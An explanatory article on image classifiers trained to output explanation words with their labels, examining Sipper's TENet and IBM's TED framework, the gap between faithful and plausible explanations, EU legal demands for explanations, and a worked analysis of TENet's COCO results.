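# Image classifiers that give explanation words with their labels: the case for built-in explanations and what they cost

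## How an image classifier can give words as well as labels

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs one or more labels for it from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "bed". Most are now deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings (the weights) come from training on many example pictures. They can be very accurate, but they give no reason for a label, and nobody can find the reason by reading millions of weights. Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to supply it. For pictures, the explanation is often a heat map, which colours the regions that counted most towards the label. It can also take the form of explanation words, which are words or sentences that a system outputs to account for its label.

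One way to get explanation words is to train the classifier itself to output them, as Sipper (2024) did in *Task and Explanation Network* with a network called TENet. For one photograph, TENet gave the labels "cat", "tie" and "bed", and explanation words including "sitting", "brown" and "striped".

### From pixels to a label

A computer represents that photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. At 400 by 400 pixels, the size Sipper used, that is 480,000 numbers.

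The backbone, by far the largest part of the network, turns them into a much shorter list of numbers called features, or together the feature vector. ResNet-50, a common backbone, produces 2,048 features. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multi-Label Image Classification With Deep Learning*, say the usual backbones are ResNets, which are good at picking up local patterns, and Vision Transformers, which relate distant parts of the picture to each other. A feature rarely corresponds to anything with a name. Its value might rise with fur, with fur against a dark background, or with some mixture that no one has a word for.

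A head is a final layer that turns the features into one kind of output. For each label, a simple head holds one weight per feature plus one extra number, the bias, and adds everything up:

$$z = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_Nx_N$$

Here the $x$ values are the features, the $w$ values are the weights, and $b$ is the bias. The result $z$ is the label's logit, a score that can be any number, positive or negative. Google's *Logistic regression*, a page from a machine-learning course, has an example that could be the calculation for the label "cat" in a network with only three features. The bias is 1, the weights are 2, −1 and 5, and the features are 0, 10 and 2, so the logit is 1 + 0 − 10 + 10 = 1.

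The sigmoid function squeezes the logit into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, a logit of 1 becomes 0.731 and a logit of 5 becomes 0.993. The toy network's logit for "cat" is 1, so it gives "cat" a probability of about 73%. Finally, a rule chooses which labels to output, such as every label above 50% or a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones.

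### One label or several

In single-label classification, each picture gets exactly one label, normally for the object that dominates it. In multi-label classification, a picture can have several labels, and the correct answer is a list with one entry per possible label, which is 1 if the thing is in the picture and 0 if not.

The two settings need different final steps. Google's *Neural networks*, from the same course, runs a picture of a pear through both. With a separate sigmoid for each fruit, the network gives apple 0.34, orange 0.18, pear 0.84 and grape 0.07. These scores can add up to more than 1 (here, 1.43) because each is for a separate yes-or-no question. Softmax, the single-label alternative, makes the scores add up to 1, and pear drops to 0.63. A higher score for one fruit then means lower scores for the others, so softmax doesn't suit a picture of a bowl of apples and oranges,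 where both labels are correct.

*An Ensemble-Based Two-Step Framework for Classification of Pap Smear Cell Images* (2025) describes a multi-label classifier with only two labels. A backbone turns a microscope image into a feature vector, and a head turns the vector into two logits, one for healthy cells and one for unhealthy cells. Each logit gets a sigmoid because both kinds of cell can appear in the same image.

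A multi-label classifier can also output words that describe a picture if its list of labels contains words like "striped" and "sitting" instead of "cat" and "bed". The output is a yes or no for each word, with no grammar. Whole sentences require an extra component, usually a text generator that produces one word after another.

### Measuring error, and training on two tasks

Training needs a number for how wrong an output is, the loss. For yes-or-no outputs the standard choice is binary cross-entropy. The notes of DS100, a university data-science course, give it as two cases: the loss is $-\log(p)$ if the right answer is 1, and $-\log(1-p)$ if the right answer is 0. Suppose the photograph shows a cat and a tie but no dog, and the network produces these logits:

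| Label | In the photograph? | Logit | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | yes | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| tie | yes | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| dog | no | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The logs are natural logarithms, and the "tie" row matches the worked value on the *BCEWithLogitsLoss* documentation page for PyTorch, a widely used programming library. The average loss is 0.40. Most of it comes from the dog, to which the network gave a probability of 0.5. Confident mistakes add much more to the loss. A logit of 5 for an absent dog would have added 5.01 instead of 0.69. Training adjusts every weight in the network slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with more photographs.

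Now give the network a second head, for words, that takes the same features as the label head. There are two losses, and training has to lower a combination of them. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, write the general form, for each training example, as

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{label}} + L_{\text{words}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much label errors count relative to errors in the explanation. This is joint training, a form of what machine-learning researchers call multi-task learning. The label loss adjusts the label head, the words loss adjusts the words head, and both adjust the backbone. So the features have to serve two purposes. Getting "striped" right takes information about pattern that "cat" may not need, and that extra information could improve the labels, or crowd out something the labels did need. To find out which, researchers compare the network with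 a single-task baseline: the same network, trained on labels alone.

The words head also needs examples written by people about the pictures. Ras and colleagues count the difficulty of obtaining such data among the main drawbacks of the approach. Because the head learns from these examples, the words loss measures how far the output is from what people wrote. Nothing in the sum above measures whether the words have anything to do with how the network arrived at its label.

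### Built-in and post-hoc explanations

Camburu's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), divides explanation methods into two types. Post-hoc methods are separate from the model and aim to explain it after training, without changing it. Self-explanatory models contain a module that generates explanations for their own predictions. Built-in explanations come from this second type, which is trained to output an explanation as well as a prediction. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design" as other names for the same family.

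Camburu points out that joint training influences the part of the model that makes the predictions, for better or worse, whereas a post-hoc method cannot change the predictions.

Post-hoc explanations of image classifications are often visual. LIME, the method of *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), highlights the patches of a picture that favoured a given label. Post-hoc explanations can also be verbal. *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (2024) describes a procedure that finds the units in a trained classifier that most influenced a prediction. It pairs each unit with a phrase for the pattern that activates it and a rough position in the picture, then turns the result into text. Built-in and post-hoc explanations therefore differ in where they come from, but either kind can be written in words and still be wrong.

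### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can be wrong in more than one way. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that researchers had often conflated: plausibility, "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness, "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Camburu defines faithfulness similarly, as how accurately an explanation describes the model's decision-making process, and distinguishes it from correctness, which is whether the explanation gives a good argument for the answer, regardless of how the model reached it.

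An invented example shows how a classifier's explanation can differ from its basis for choosing a label. A nature reserve trains a network to label its birds and to output a sentence about each one. Nearly all of its heron photographs show the bird standing in reeds, and few of its other photographs contain reeds. The network therefore learns a feature that responds to thin vertical stalks, because this is an easy way to reduce the label loss. It learns to write its sentences from examples by volunteers, who describe herons the way birdwatchers do.

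Someone then gives the network a new photograph of a heron among reeds. The network outputs "heron" and the sentence "It has a long neck and a dagger-shaped bill." The bird does have both, and they are good grounds for calling it a heron, so the sentence is correct in Camburu's sense and would convince any birdwatcher. But if the reserve's staff paint out the bird and leave the reeds, the label is still "heron", and if they paint out the reeds and leave the bird, the label disappears. This means the neck and bill did not affect the label. The sentence may have come from the reeds too, because training photographs with reeds tended to have descriptions that mentioned necks and bills.

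Real classifiers have had this kind of fault, though the known examples gave labels without explanation sentences. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier that was very accurate at recognising horses in a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag, a bit of text in the corner, and the classifier relied mainly on that tag. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the "horse" decision, and pasting one onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse". That classifier used an older technique. The researchers also trained a deep network on the same collection, and it did respond to the horse and rider, but it recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the picture, which for aeroplanes was mostly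 plain blue.

Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge receives a prediction of whether an offender will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also warn that a text generator trained on human explanations favours plausibility, with no guarantee of faithfulness, and that a built-in explanation has to pass the same tests as a post-hoc one. They think few explanations will ever be perfectly faithful, so they would measure faithfulness by degree. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both the definitions and the graded view.

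### Three orders of computation

How much the words could have had to do with the label depends partly on which of them the network computes first. There are three possibilities:

- Side by side: the backbone produces features, one head turns them into labels and another turns them into words. TENet works this way.
- Label first: the network computes the label, then generates the words from the label, usually together with the image features. Ras and colleagues describe an early system from 2016 that takes the class as an extra input to its text generator.
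- Words first: the network computes the words, then works out the label from them. If the label can draw on nothing else, the words form a bottleneck, a layer of human-readable words or concepts through which all the information for the label must pass.

Camburu, whose experiments used pairs of sentences and no pictures, calls the label-first order "Predict then Explain" and the words-first order "Explain then Predict". If we overwrote a trained network's words just after it computed them, the label could change in a words-first network. It would stay the same in a side-by-side or label-first network, because the label is not computed from the words.

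People who want image classifiers to give reasons disagree about which of these routes to take, or whether to take any. Sipper holds that a deep network should always explain its output, and should learn to do so together with its task. A second position is to train the classifier only to predict labels and explain its output afterwards (post hoc), which does not affect its accuracy. A third is to make the label depend on the words, so that readers can see what the label was based on.

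## The argument that explaining is part of the task

Sipper begins with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said in a 2023 interview that researchers had designed the learning algorithm, but said of the trained networks that "we don't really understand exactly how they do those things". Sipper responds with a tenet: "A deep network should (always) provide an explanation for its output." By "always", Sipper includes even a network that looks for ties in photographs, whereas most people who call for explanations have in mind medicine, lending or the courts, where a bad decision can do serious harm.

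Sipper doesn't set the argument out step by step. With the missing steps filled in, it goes roughly like this:

1. We do not understand how trained networks arrive at their outputs.
2. A system whose workings we do not understand should explain its outputs.
3. A network that has learned to output suitable words along with its labels is explaining those labels.
4. So we should train networks to output such words along with their labels.

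Hardly anyone disputes that we lack this understanding, and Camburu gives an example of why it matters. Neural networks were much better than traditional methods at predicting which pneumonia patients were in danger. But in the training records, patients with a history of asthma died less often, even though they were at higher risk, because doctors treated them faster. A hospital that used a model relying on this pattern could have sent its most vulnerable patients home.

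Whether the network itself has to do the explaining is more debatable, and researchers who prefer post-hoc methods think it does not.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that a network explains its labels by outputting words with them. If that claim is false, training on words does nothing about the ignorance that Hinton described. Yet Sipper gives little argument for it. TENet shows that one network can output labels and fitting words about the same picture, so the proposal is feasible. Sipper also points out that the two outputs share all of the network's weights except those in the final layer, and contrasts this with adding a separate module for explanations. Shared weights make it possible for the label and the words to depend on the same features, but they can still depend on different ones.

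### Teaching the reasons along with the answers

Hind, Wei and colleagues at IBM had made a stronger case in 2018 with their framework *TED* (Teaching Explanations for Decisions). They compare a model to a new loan officer. A supervisor goes through some applications with the officer and gives the right decision and a reason for each, such as "insufficient salary". After a while the officer can decide new applications alone and give the same sorts of reasons. TED trains a model the same way, on examples that each contain an input, a label and an explanation.

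This argument is based on the reader's needs, and would hold even if we understood networks perfectly. Hind and colleagues observe that, outside mathematical proof, nobody has a clear definition of a valid explanation, and that what satisfies people depends on who they are. An engineer wants to know how the model works internally to fix it, while a rejected applicant wants to know whether the decision was fair and what would change it. A method designed without regard to its readers is therefore unlikely to suit them all. The most direct remedy is to have readers, or experts who share their vocabulary, supply the explanations for training. Hind, Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*, call this working from the "outside in". "Inside out" methods start from the model, and can give a loan applicant an explanation in terms of a proprietary risk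 score.

An ordinary classifier estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of label $y$ given input $x$. With explanations $e$ in the training data, there is more to estimate. Codella, Hind and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning*, write it as

$$p(y, e \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\,p(e \mid y, x)$$

The left side is the probability of a particular label together with a particular explanation. On the right, this is the probability of the label multiplied by the probability of the explanation given both the input and that label. Suppose a model gives these probabilities for one loan application (the numbers are invented):

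| Label and explanation | Probability |
|---|---|
| approve: sound finances | 0.40 |
| reject: insufficient salary | 0.30 |
| reject: too much existing debt | 0.18 |
| reject: incomplete application | 0.12 |

The probabilities of the three rejections add up to 0.60, and insufficient salary accounts for half of that. So $p(y \mid x)$ for "reject" is 0.60, $p(e \mid y, x)$ for "insufficient salary" is 0.50, and their product is the 0.30 in the table.

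The formula is a general rule of probability and doesn't fix the order of computation. One could also write $p(e \mid x)\,p(y \mid e, x)$, with the explanation first. TED is distinctive because Codella and colleagues want to predict $e$ from explanations that human experts gave in the past, so $e$ is the reason an expert would probably give for the label.

One benefit is that explanations can use words people understand, even when the input is technical. Codella and colleagues tried TED on skin-lesion photographs and on smells. For the smells, the input was about 5,000 chemical measurements of a molecule, such as the angles between its bonds. The label was how pleasant people found the smell, and the explanation was a set of ratings for qualities like "musky", "sour" and "burnt". Anyone can understand "burnt", but a list of bond angles would mean little to most people. However, the ratings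 were separate judgements of the same molecules, not reasons people gave for liking or disliking a smell. The researchers used them as explanations because data with real explanations were hard to find.

TED also makes explanations easy to score. The test examples come with explanations, so researchers can mark the model's explanations right or wrong, just as they mark its labels. Since the model can only choose from explanations in the training data, an auditor can get a full list of the reasons it might refuse a loan.

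### One class for each label and reason

In the simplest version of TED, each combination of a label and an explanation becomes its own class. Hind and colleagues give an example with eight cancer patients and three treatments. Doctors recommend treatment A to four of the patients, two for reason 1 and two for reason 2, so A splits into A1 and A2. Treatment B likewise splits into B3 and B4, and treatment C, which has a single reason, becomes C5. An ordinary classification algorithm then learns five classes instead of three. When it predicts A2 for a new patient, a final step separates this into "treatment A" and "reason 2".

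This works with any classification algorithm, and a company can use it without revealing how its model works. Hind and colleagues count that as an advantage, but it also means that users can't learn how the model works from the explanation.

Fusing the two guarantees that each label comes with a reason it was paired with in training, so the model cannot output "approve: insufficient salary". A network with two separate heads, which Codella and colleagues also tried and which is TENet's design, has no such guarantee, because each head's output is chosen independently of the other's. But fusing can make the model output the less likely label. In the loan table, rejection is more likely than approval, at 0.60 to 0.40, but rejection is split among three classes. The most likely single class is therefore "approve: sound finances", and a model that outputs its top class would approve the loan.

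Hind and colleagues tested the fused version on tic-tac-toe. A short set of rules gave each of 4,520 board positions a preferred move and a reason for it: it wins, it blocks the opponent, it makes a threat, or it takes the best empty square. A small neural network learned from 90% of the positions. On the rest, it gave the correct explanation 96.3% of the time. It chose the right move 97.4% of the time, slightly more often than a baseline trained only to choose moves (96.5%).

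A second test used about 10,000 real applications for home-equity credit, and explanation accuracy was 99.4%. These applications also lacked explanations, so the researchers derived some from two rules. The rules predicted who would repay with only 72% accuracy, and the researchers changed the real outcomes to match the rules wherever the two disagreed. Hind and colleagues concede that the scores may be artificially high. In both tests, the same rules produced the labels and the explanations, so every explanation was correct by construction. A model only had to recover those rules, which are more consistent than the reasons people give.

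The 2020 experiments, also on partly synthetic data, made the task somewhat harder. Hind and colleagues found that accuracy held up with more than 30 possible explanations and fell gradually as they made the explanations less consistent. They could also remove 90% of the training explanations with little loss, by training a model on the remaining 10% to supply the missing ones. This would reduce the time people spend writing explanations, though earlier studies of annotators had found that giving a reason adds almost no time if the annotator does it while choosing the label.

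Reasons are harder to supply for labels that already exist. Hind and colleagues give the example of a borrower who defaulted. The label comes from events, and someone reading the original application may have no idea why the borrower defaulted. People label photographs easily, but Hind and colleagues remark that it is probably easier to explain a loan refusal than to explain why a photo shows a cat. A loan officer works from criteria and can state them, while most people recognize a cat without consciously using any. TED's argument is therefore stronger for decisions that people already make for stated reasons than for everyday image classification. TENet learned its words from captions, which people wrote to describe photographs, not to justify labels.

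### The legal demand for explanations

European law adds a practical reason to treat explaining as part of the task. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, calls for "meaningful information" about the logic of automated decisions. *Teaching Meaningful Explanations* (Codella, Hind and colleagues, 2018) quotes official guidance that organisations should find simple ways to tell people "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on in reaching the decision". TED can supply simple explanations, but it does not look for the criteria behind the actual decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, lets people seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system demand an explanation from the organisation that used it. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the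 AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, all remaining provisions took effect on that date unless a July amendment had postponed them. That amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change Article 86, but it postponed the rules that class the relevant systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027, so the right probably has little practical effect until then. Most systems already on the market by that date will come under the Act only if their design changes significantly. BEUC (2026), a European consumer group, wants explanations under Article 86 to be good enough for people to challenge a decision. However, both laws place the duty on the organisation, which could try to meet it with a post-hoc method or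 a letter from a member of staff.

### Whether the extra output is an explanation

Requiring every network to output an explanation would not guarantee that the output is one. For example, TENet's words head could be replaced with a head that guesses which brand of camera took the photograph. The training procedure would be the same, and the guesses might even be accurate, but nobody would think that "Nikon" explains "cat". If "striped" and "sitting" do explain "cat", it must be because of some relation between those words and the label, which training two heads together does not create by itself.

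Sipper anticipates part of this objection, writing that the words "may be considered as an explanation or at least an explanatory addendum". Simon Prince also wrote in a 2023 textbook that the field has "no concrete definition" of terms like "explainable". This is a fair answer to a critic who rules the words out by definition, but I don't think it can do more, because it weakens the tenet as much as the objection. If nearly anything can count as an explanation, then networks can meet the demand to always provide one by doing almost nothing. A term with disputed borders can also still have clear cases, and the camera brand is one. Sipper does apply a standard elsewhere, asking in the paper's abstract for an explanation of why the network did the task as it did, and in its conclusion for an account of how. A list of things in the picture provides neither, unless those things also led to the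 label.

TED has a better answer because Codella and colleagues define an explanation as information beyond the output "that can be used to verify the output". Ideally, it lets the reader work out independently whether the output is right. The heron sentence from the nature reserve meets this definition, because a visitor can check the neck and bill against the photograph and agree that the bird is a heron, even though the network relied on the reeds. This check is useful regardless of how the network works. Hind and colleagues openly accept that TED "does not attempt to probe the reasoning process of a model" and tries instead to replicate the reasoning of a human user.

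This argument supports the proposal, but not for the reason Sipper gave. Training a network with TED to give an expert's reasons doesn't help us understand the network. Suppose doctors had written a reason for every patient in the pneumonia records. None would have written "low risk because of asthma", so a model that relied on asthma would have to give a different reason from the list, perhaps "low risk because of mild symptoms". The doctor on duty would see that this was false and overrule the model if the patient was struggling to breathe, but if the symptoms did look mild, the doctor would accept the explanation and might send the asthmatic patient home.

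Codella and colleagues expect users to trust a system more the more its explanations match their intuitions. In the pneumonia case that trust would be a mistake, the same mistake Jacovi and Goldberg feared from their judge. To discover the problem with asthma, the hospital would have to examine the model itself, for instance by deleting "asthma" from a patient's record and checking whether the predicted risk goes up.

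## One network with two heads: TENet step by step

TENet needed photographs with both labels and words. Sipper took them from COCO (Common Objects in Context), one of the most widely used collections in image recognition. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), who describe the collection in *Microsoft COCO*, wanted cluttered everyday scenes, but searching a photo-sharing site for "dog" mostly returned large dogs in the middle of the frame. So they searched for pairs such as "dog + car", which returned photographs that usually contained several other kinds of object too. For each photograph, eight online workers marked which kinds of object from a fixed list it contained. Each photograph also has five captions.

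The version TENet uses has 118,287 photographs for training and 5,000 for validation, which tests the network on photographs it did not train on.

### The 91 classes

Sipper gives the number of object classes in COCO as 91, and TENet's label head has 91 outputs, but only 80 are in use. Dataset Ninja, a website that catalogues image collections, also counts 80 classes. Lin and colleagues proposed 91 categories but left 11 out of the released labels. Hats, shoes and eyeglasses were too numerous, and blenders and hairbrushes too rare. Mirrors, windows, doors and street signs were hard to label consistently, and people confused plates with bowls and desks with dining tables. COCO's files keep the original category numbers, which run up to 90 with gaps. A program that uses those numbers as positions in a list starting at zero needs 91 places, which may be why TENet has 91 outputs.

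For 11 of the outputs, the right answer is "no" for every photograph. This does little harm, since the network can quickly learn to keep them near zero. The explanation words do include these objects, because caption writers mention hats and mirrors whenever they see them. TENet could correctly give "hat" as a word but never as a label.

### Turning captions into yes-or-no questions

The captions contain 30,567 different words, nearly half of which (14,065) appear only once. Sipper kept words that appear at least four times and have at least three letters, which leaves about 11,000, and then took the 1,000 most frequent. The length rule affects the final list because it removes common words like "a", "in", "on" and "of", but the four-appearance rule doesn't, because words that appear fewer than four times could not have reached the top 1,000.

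Researchers who work with word lists usually delete stop words, such as "the", "and" and "with", because they appear in nearly every text and say little about its subject. Sipper mentions no such step. If stop words had stayed in, they would have been among the most frequent words in the vocabulary, and the network would have learned to output them for almost every photograph, which would have inflated its word scores. None of the 40 words in the four sample outputs is "the", "and" or "with", so Sipper very probably deleted them.

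Each photograph now has 1,091 target values, 91 for the classes and 1,000 for the words, and each value is 0 or 1. A word presumably gets a 1 if any of the five captions uses it. This discards everything else about the captions, including word order, grammar and which adjective went with which noun. "A striped cat beside a brown tie" and "a brown cat beside a striped tie" would produce the same targets.

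### The backbone and the heads

Sipper tried six backbones from PyTorch's library in more than 200 preliminary experiments, each taking a day or two on a university computer cluster. ResNet-50 and a much smaller network, RegNet_Y_400MF, did best. These networks normally end in one layer that outputs scores for a list of classes. TENet replaces this layer with two, one for COCO's classes and one for the explanation words.

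Both heads are linear, so each output is a bias plus a weighted sum of the features. With ResNet-50, each word needs 2,048 weights and one bias, which makes 2,049 parameters (adjustable numbers in the network), so 1,000 words need 2,049,000.

| Part | ResNet-50 | RegNet_Y_400MF |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 2,048 | 440 |
| Parameters in the backbone | 23.5 million | 3.9 million |
| Parameters in the label head | 186,459 | 40,131 |
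| Parameters in the words head | 2,049,000 | 441,000 |

The words head makes the ResNet-50 version about 9% larger than the same network with labels alone, and the RegNet version about 11% larger. Computation grows by a smaller percentage, because the backbone reuses its weights across the picture, while the heads use theirs once. These increases are too small to be a serious objection to adding words, though the cost of getting captions may be one.

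Training ran for 20 passes through the photographs in batches of 32, adjusting the weights about 74,000 times. For each batch, the program computed one binary cross-entropy loss for the classes and another for the words, then added them. This is equivalent to setting $\alpha$ to 1 in the general formula for joint training. Sipper calls using the same backbone for both tasks "weight overloading".

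### How each task changes the features

The effect of one task on the other can be worked out exactly. Take a single yes-or-no output with logit $z$, probability $p$ and correct answer $y$. Its loss, written as one formula, is

$$\ell = -y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

Training needs to know how the loss changes when the logit changes slightly. By the chain rule, this is the slope of the loss with respect to $p$ multiplied by the slope of $p$ with respect to $z$:

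$$\frac{d\ell}{dz} = \frac{p-y}{p(1-p)} \times p(1-p) = p - y$$

So the slope is the error. If the image contains a cat and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.73, the slope is −0.27, which means raising the logit would lower the loss.

Raising feature $h_i$ by a tiny amount raises the logit by $w_i$ times that amount, so the slope of the loss with respect to the feature is $(p-y)w_i$. To get the slope for the whole label loss, add this up over the 91 classes and divide by 91, because PyTorch's binary cross-entropy averages over the outputs unless told otherwise. The words work the same way, with 1,000 in place of 91. Adding the two losses gives

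$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \frac{W_c^{\top}(p-y)}{91} + \frac{W_w^{\top}(q-t)}{1000}$$

$h$ is the list of features, and $W_c$ and $W_w$ are the tables of weights in the label head and the words head. For the classes, $p$ and $y$ are now whole lists of probabilities and correct answers, and $q$ and $t$ are the corresponding lists for the words. The symbol $\top$ swaps a table's rows and columns, so that the errors can be passed back from outputs to features.

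This sum is all that the backbone receives from either head. Suppose one feature responds to stripes, with a weight of 0.5 for the class "tie" and 2 for the word "striped" (the numbers here are invented). Consider just these two outputs:

- A photograph shows a striped tie. The network gives "tie" a probability of 0.6 and "striped" 0.2, and both should be 1. The label term is 0.5 × (−0.4) / 91 = −0.0022, and the word term is 2 × (−0.8) / 1000 = −0.0016. Both are negative, so training strengthens the feature's response to this picture, and the word helps the label.
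- A photograph shows a striped awning and no tie. The network gives "tie" 0.3, which should be 0, and "striped" 0.2, which should be 1. The label term is now 0.5 × 0.3 / 91 = +0.0016, and the word term is still −0.0016. They cancel almost exactly, and the feature stays about where it was, although both outputs are wrong.

Only experiments can show whether the two tasks help each other more than they interfere over thousands of photographs. But the formula does show that the balance between them depends partly on how many classes and words the network happens to have. Each loss is averaged over its own outputs, so an error on one class weighs as much as eleven equal errors on words. If Sipper had kept 5,000 words instead of 1,000, each word would have counted for a fifth as much. The 11 unused classes also dilute the label loss, because dividing by 91 instead of 80 makes each real class count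 for 12% less.

### Separate outputs from the same features

After training, the network computes its two sets of probabilities as

$$p = \sigma(W_c h + b_c), \qquad q = \sigma(W_w h + b_w)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and the $b$ terms are the biases. The formula for the labels contains nothing from the words head, and the formula for the words contains nothing from the label head, which is why changing the words of a side-by-side network leaves its labels as they were.

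The words therefore influenced the label only during training, by helping to shape the backbone. For a new photograph, any connection between "cat" and "striped" comes from the features that both heads use. Because both heads are linear, one could measure this overlap for any photograph by comparing how much each of the 2,048 features contributes to the "cat" logit and to the "striped" logit, though Sipper did not do this.

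To produce its final output, TENet ranks the class logits and gives the top three, then ranks the word logits and gives the top ten. There is no minimum score, so a photograph of a single cat gets three labels, and so does a photograph with none of the 80 kinds of object in it. Sipper prints the outputs for four validation photographs:

| Labels | Words |
|---|---|
| person, tie, dining table | man, standing, table, cake, woman, two, wearing, red, front, young |
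| person, backpack, skis | people, snow, mountain, man, slope, two, top, person, mountains, men |
| cat, tie, bed | cat, tie, sitting, top, brown, black, white, striped, bed, close |
| person, tennis racket, chair | tennis, player, court, racket, woman, playing, racquet, holding, ball, man |

Sipper finds the labels "quite coherent" and the words "tenable", which seems fair. The words are good descriptions of the pictures. "Snow", "slope" and "mountain" suit a photograph with skis in it, and a person who saw only the words for the tennis photograph could guess what it showed.

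The output also shows that the two heads are independent. No explanation word corresponds to the tie in the first photograph, the backpack in the second or the chair in the fourth. In the third photograph, all three labels also appear among the words, but a label can hardly explain itself. The words describe the picture as a whole, and nothing links them to particular labels, so "striped" might describe the cat, the tie or the bed.

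Many of the words also repeat each other. The skiing photograph has "people", "person", "man" and "men", as well as "mountain" and "mountains", so six of its ten words are about two things. The tennis photograph has both "racket" and "racquet". The network makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each form of a word, so if captions often use both spellings for the same sort of picture, it scores well by outputting both. "Top", "front" and "close" look like leftovers from "on top of", "in front of" and "close up", and mean little without the words that the length rule removed.

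### Scoring a photograph by hand

Sipper scores the three labels by the share that are correct, and the ten words by the share that appear in the captions. A photograph's overall score is the average of the two.

The paper doesn't give the correct answers for the cat photograph, so suppose that COCO lists a cat, a tie and a bed. All three labels are then correct, and the label score is 3/3 = 1. Suppose also that the five captions together contain "cat", "tie", "sitting", "top", "striped" and "bed", but not "brown", "black", "white" or "close". The word score is then 6/10 = 0.6, and the overall score is 0.8.

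If the cat is brown but none of the five people mentioned the color, "brown" counts as an error even though it is true. Words score when people would reliably write them, even if other words would be more informative.

The highest possible label score depends on how many kinds of object COCO lists for a photograph, because the network must always name three. If COCO lists only a cat, even a perfect network must also name two wrong objects, so it can score no higher than 1/3. With two kinds of object the limit is 2/3, and the score can reach 1 only with three or more.

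### The results

Sipper trained each of the two chosen backbones ten times. The scores are averages over the validation photographs:

| Backbone | Label score, range | Label score, mean | Word score, range | Word score, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.631–0.643 | 0.636 | 0.518–0.522 | 0.520 |
| RegNet_Y_400MF | 0.638–0.642 | 0.640 | 0.535–0.539 | 0.538 |

On average, about 1.9 of the three labels and a little over five of the ten words are correct. The two backbones are nearly level on labels, but every RegNet run beat every ResNet-50 run on words, even though RegNet's backbone has only a sixth as many parameters. So a small backbone has enough capacity for both tasks, at least at this level of performance. These results don't show that smaller backbones are better, because the settings may have suited RegNet.

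Sipper acknowledges that the scores may look low, but replies that getting even some of several correct labels is useful. A stronger reply is that there are limits on how high the label score can go, which can be estimated from COCO's published statistics.

The highest attainable average depends on how many photographs have one, two, or three or more kinds of object. According to *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* (2021), COCO photographs have 2.9 kinds of object on average, and as many as 18. Lin and colleagues give an average of 3.5, but they counted all 91 proposed categories. *Learn to Predict Sets Using Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2020) reports that most photographs have between one and three kinds, only a handful have more than ten, and about 700 of some 83,000 training photographs have none.

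These figures don't settle the exact shares, but they narrow them down. If the counts cluster fairly tightly around the average, following what statisticians call a Poisson distribution (shifted to start at one), then about 15% of photographs have one kind of object, 28% have two and 57% have three or more. The ceiling is then

$$\frac{0.15 \times 1 + 0.28 \times 2 + 0.57 \times 3}{3} \approx 0.81$$

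If the counts are much more spread out, following a geometric distribution with the same average, the shares are 34%, 23% and 43%, and the ceiling falls to 0.70. But under that distribution, over a thousand training photographs would contain more than ten kinds of object, far more than a handful. So the true ceiling is probably in the upper half of the range, about 0.75 to 0.81, and TENet reaches roughly 80 to 85% of it.

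The low-end comparison is a program that ignores the picture and always answers with the three most common classes. Dataset Ninja lists 66,808 photographs with a person, 13,354 with a chair and 12,786 with a car, out of 123,287 in the combined training and validation sets. Always answering "person, chair, car" would therefore score (0.542 + 0.108 + 0.104) / 3 = 0.25. TENet scores far higher, so its labels do depend on what is in the picture.

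The word score is harder to interpret. The highest possible score is also below 1, because a photograph's captions may be too short and similar to contain ten different vocabulary words. Always giving the ten most common words could earn a substantial score, but Sipper doesn't publish the word counts needed to calculate it. "Man" appears in three of the four sample outputs, and "two" and "top" appear in two each.

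### An outside comparison

Other researchers have used the same method to score classifiers trained only on labels. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *CNN-RNN*, took the top three labels for each COCO photograph and reported the percentage that were correct.

| Method | Share of three labels correct |
|---|---|
| Always "person, chair, car" | 0.25 (estimate) |
| Labels only, softmax (Wang and colleagues) | 0.602 |
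| Labels only, binary cross-entropy (Wang and colleagues) | 0.617 |
| TENet with ResNet-50 | 0.636 |
| TENet with RegNet_Y_400MF | 0.640 |
| Highest attainable | 0.75–0.81 (estimate) |

Wang and colleagues also reported that, with binary cross-entropy, the top three included 65.0% of all true labels. Combined with the 61.7% figure, this gives 3 × 0.617 / 0.650 ≈ 2.85 true labels per photograph, close to the published average of 2.9.

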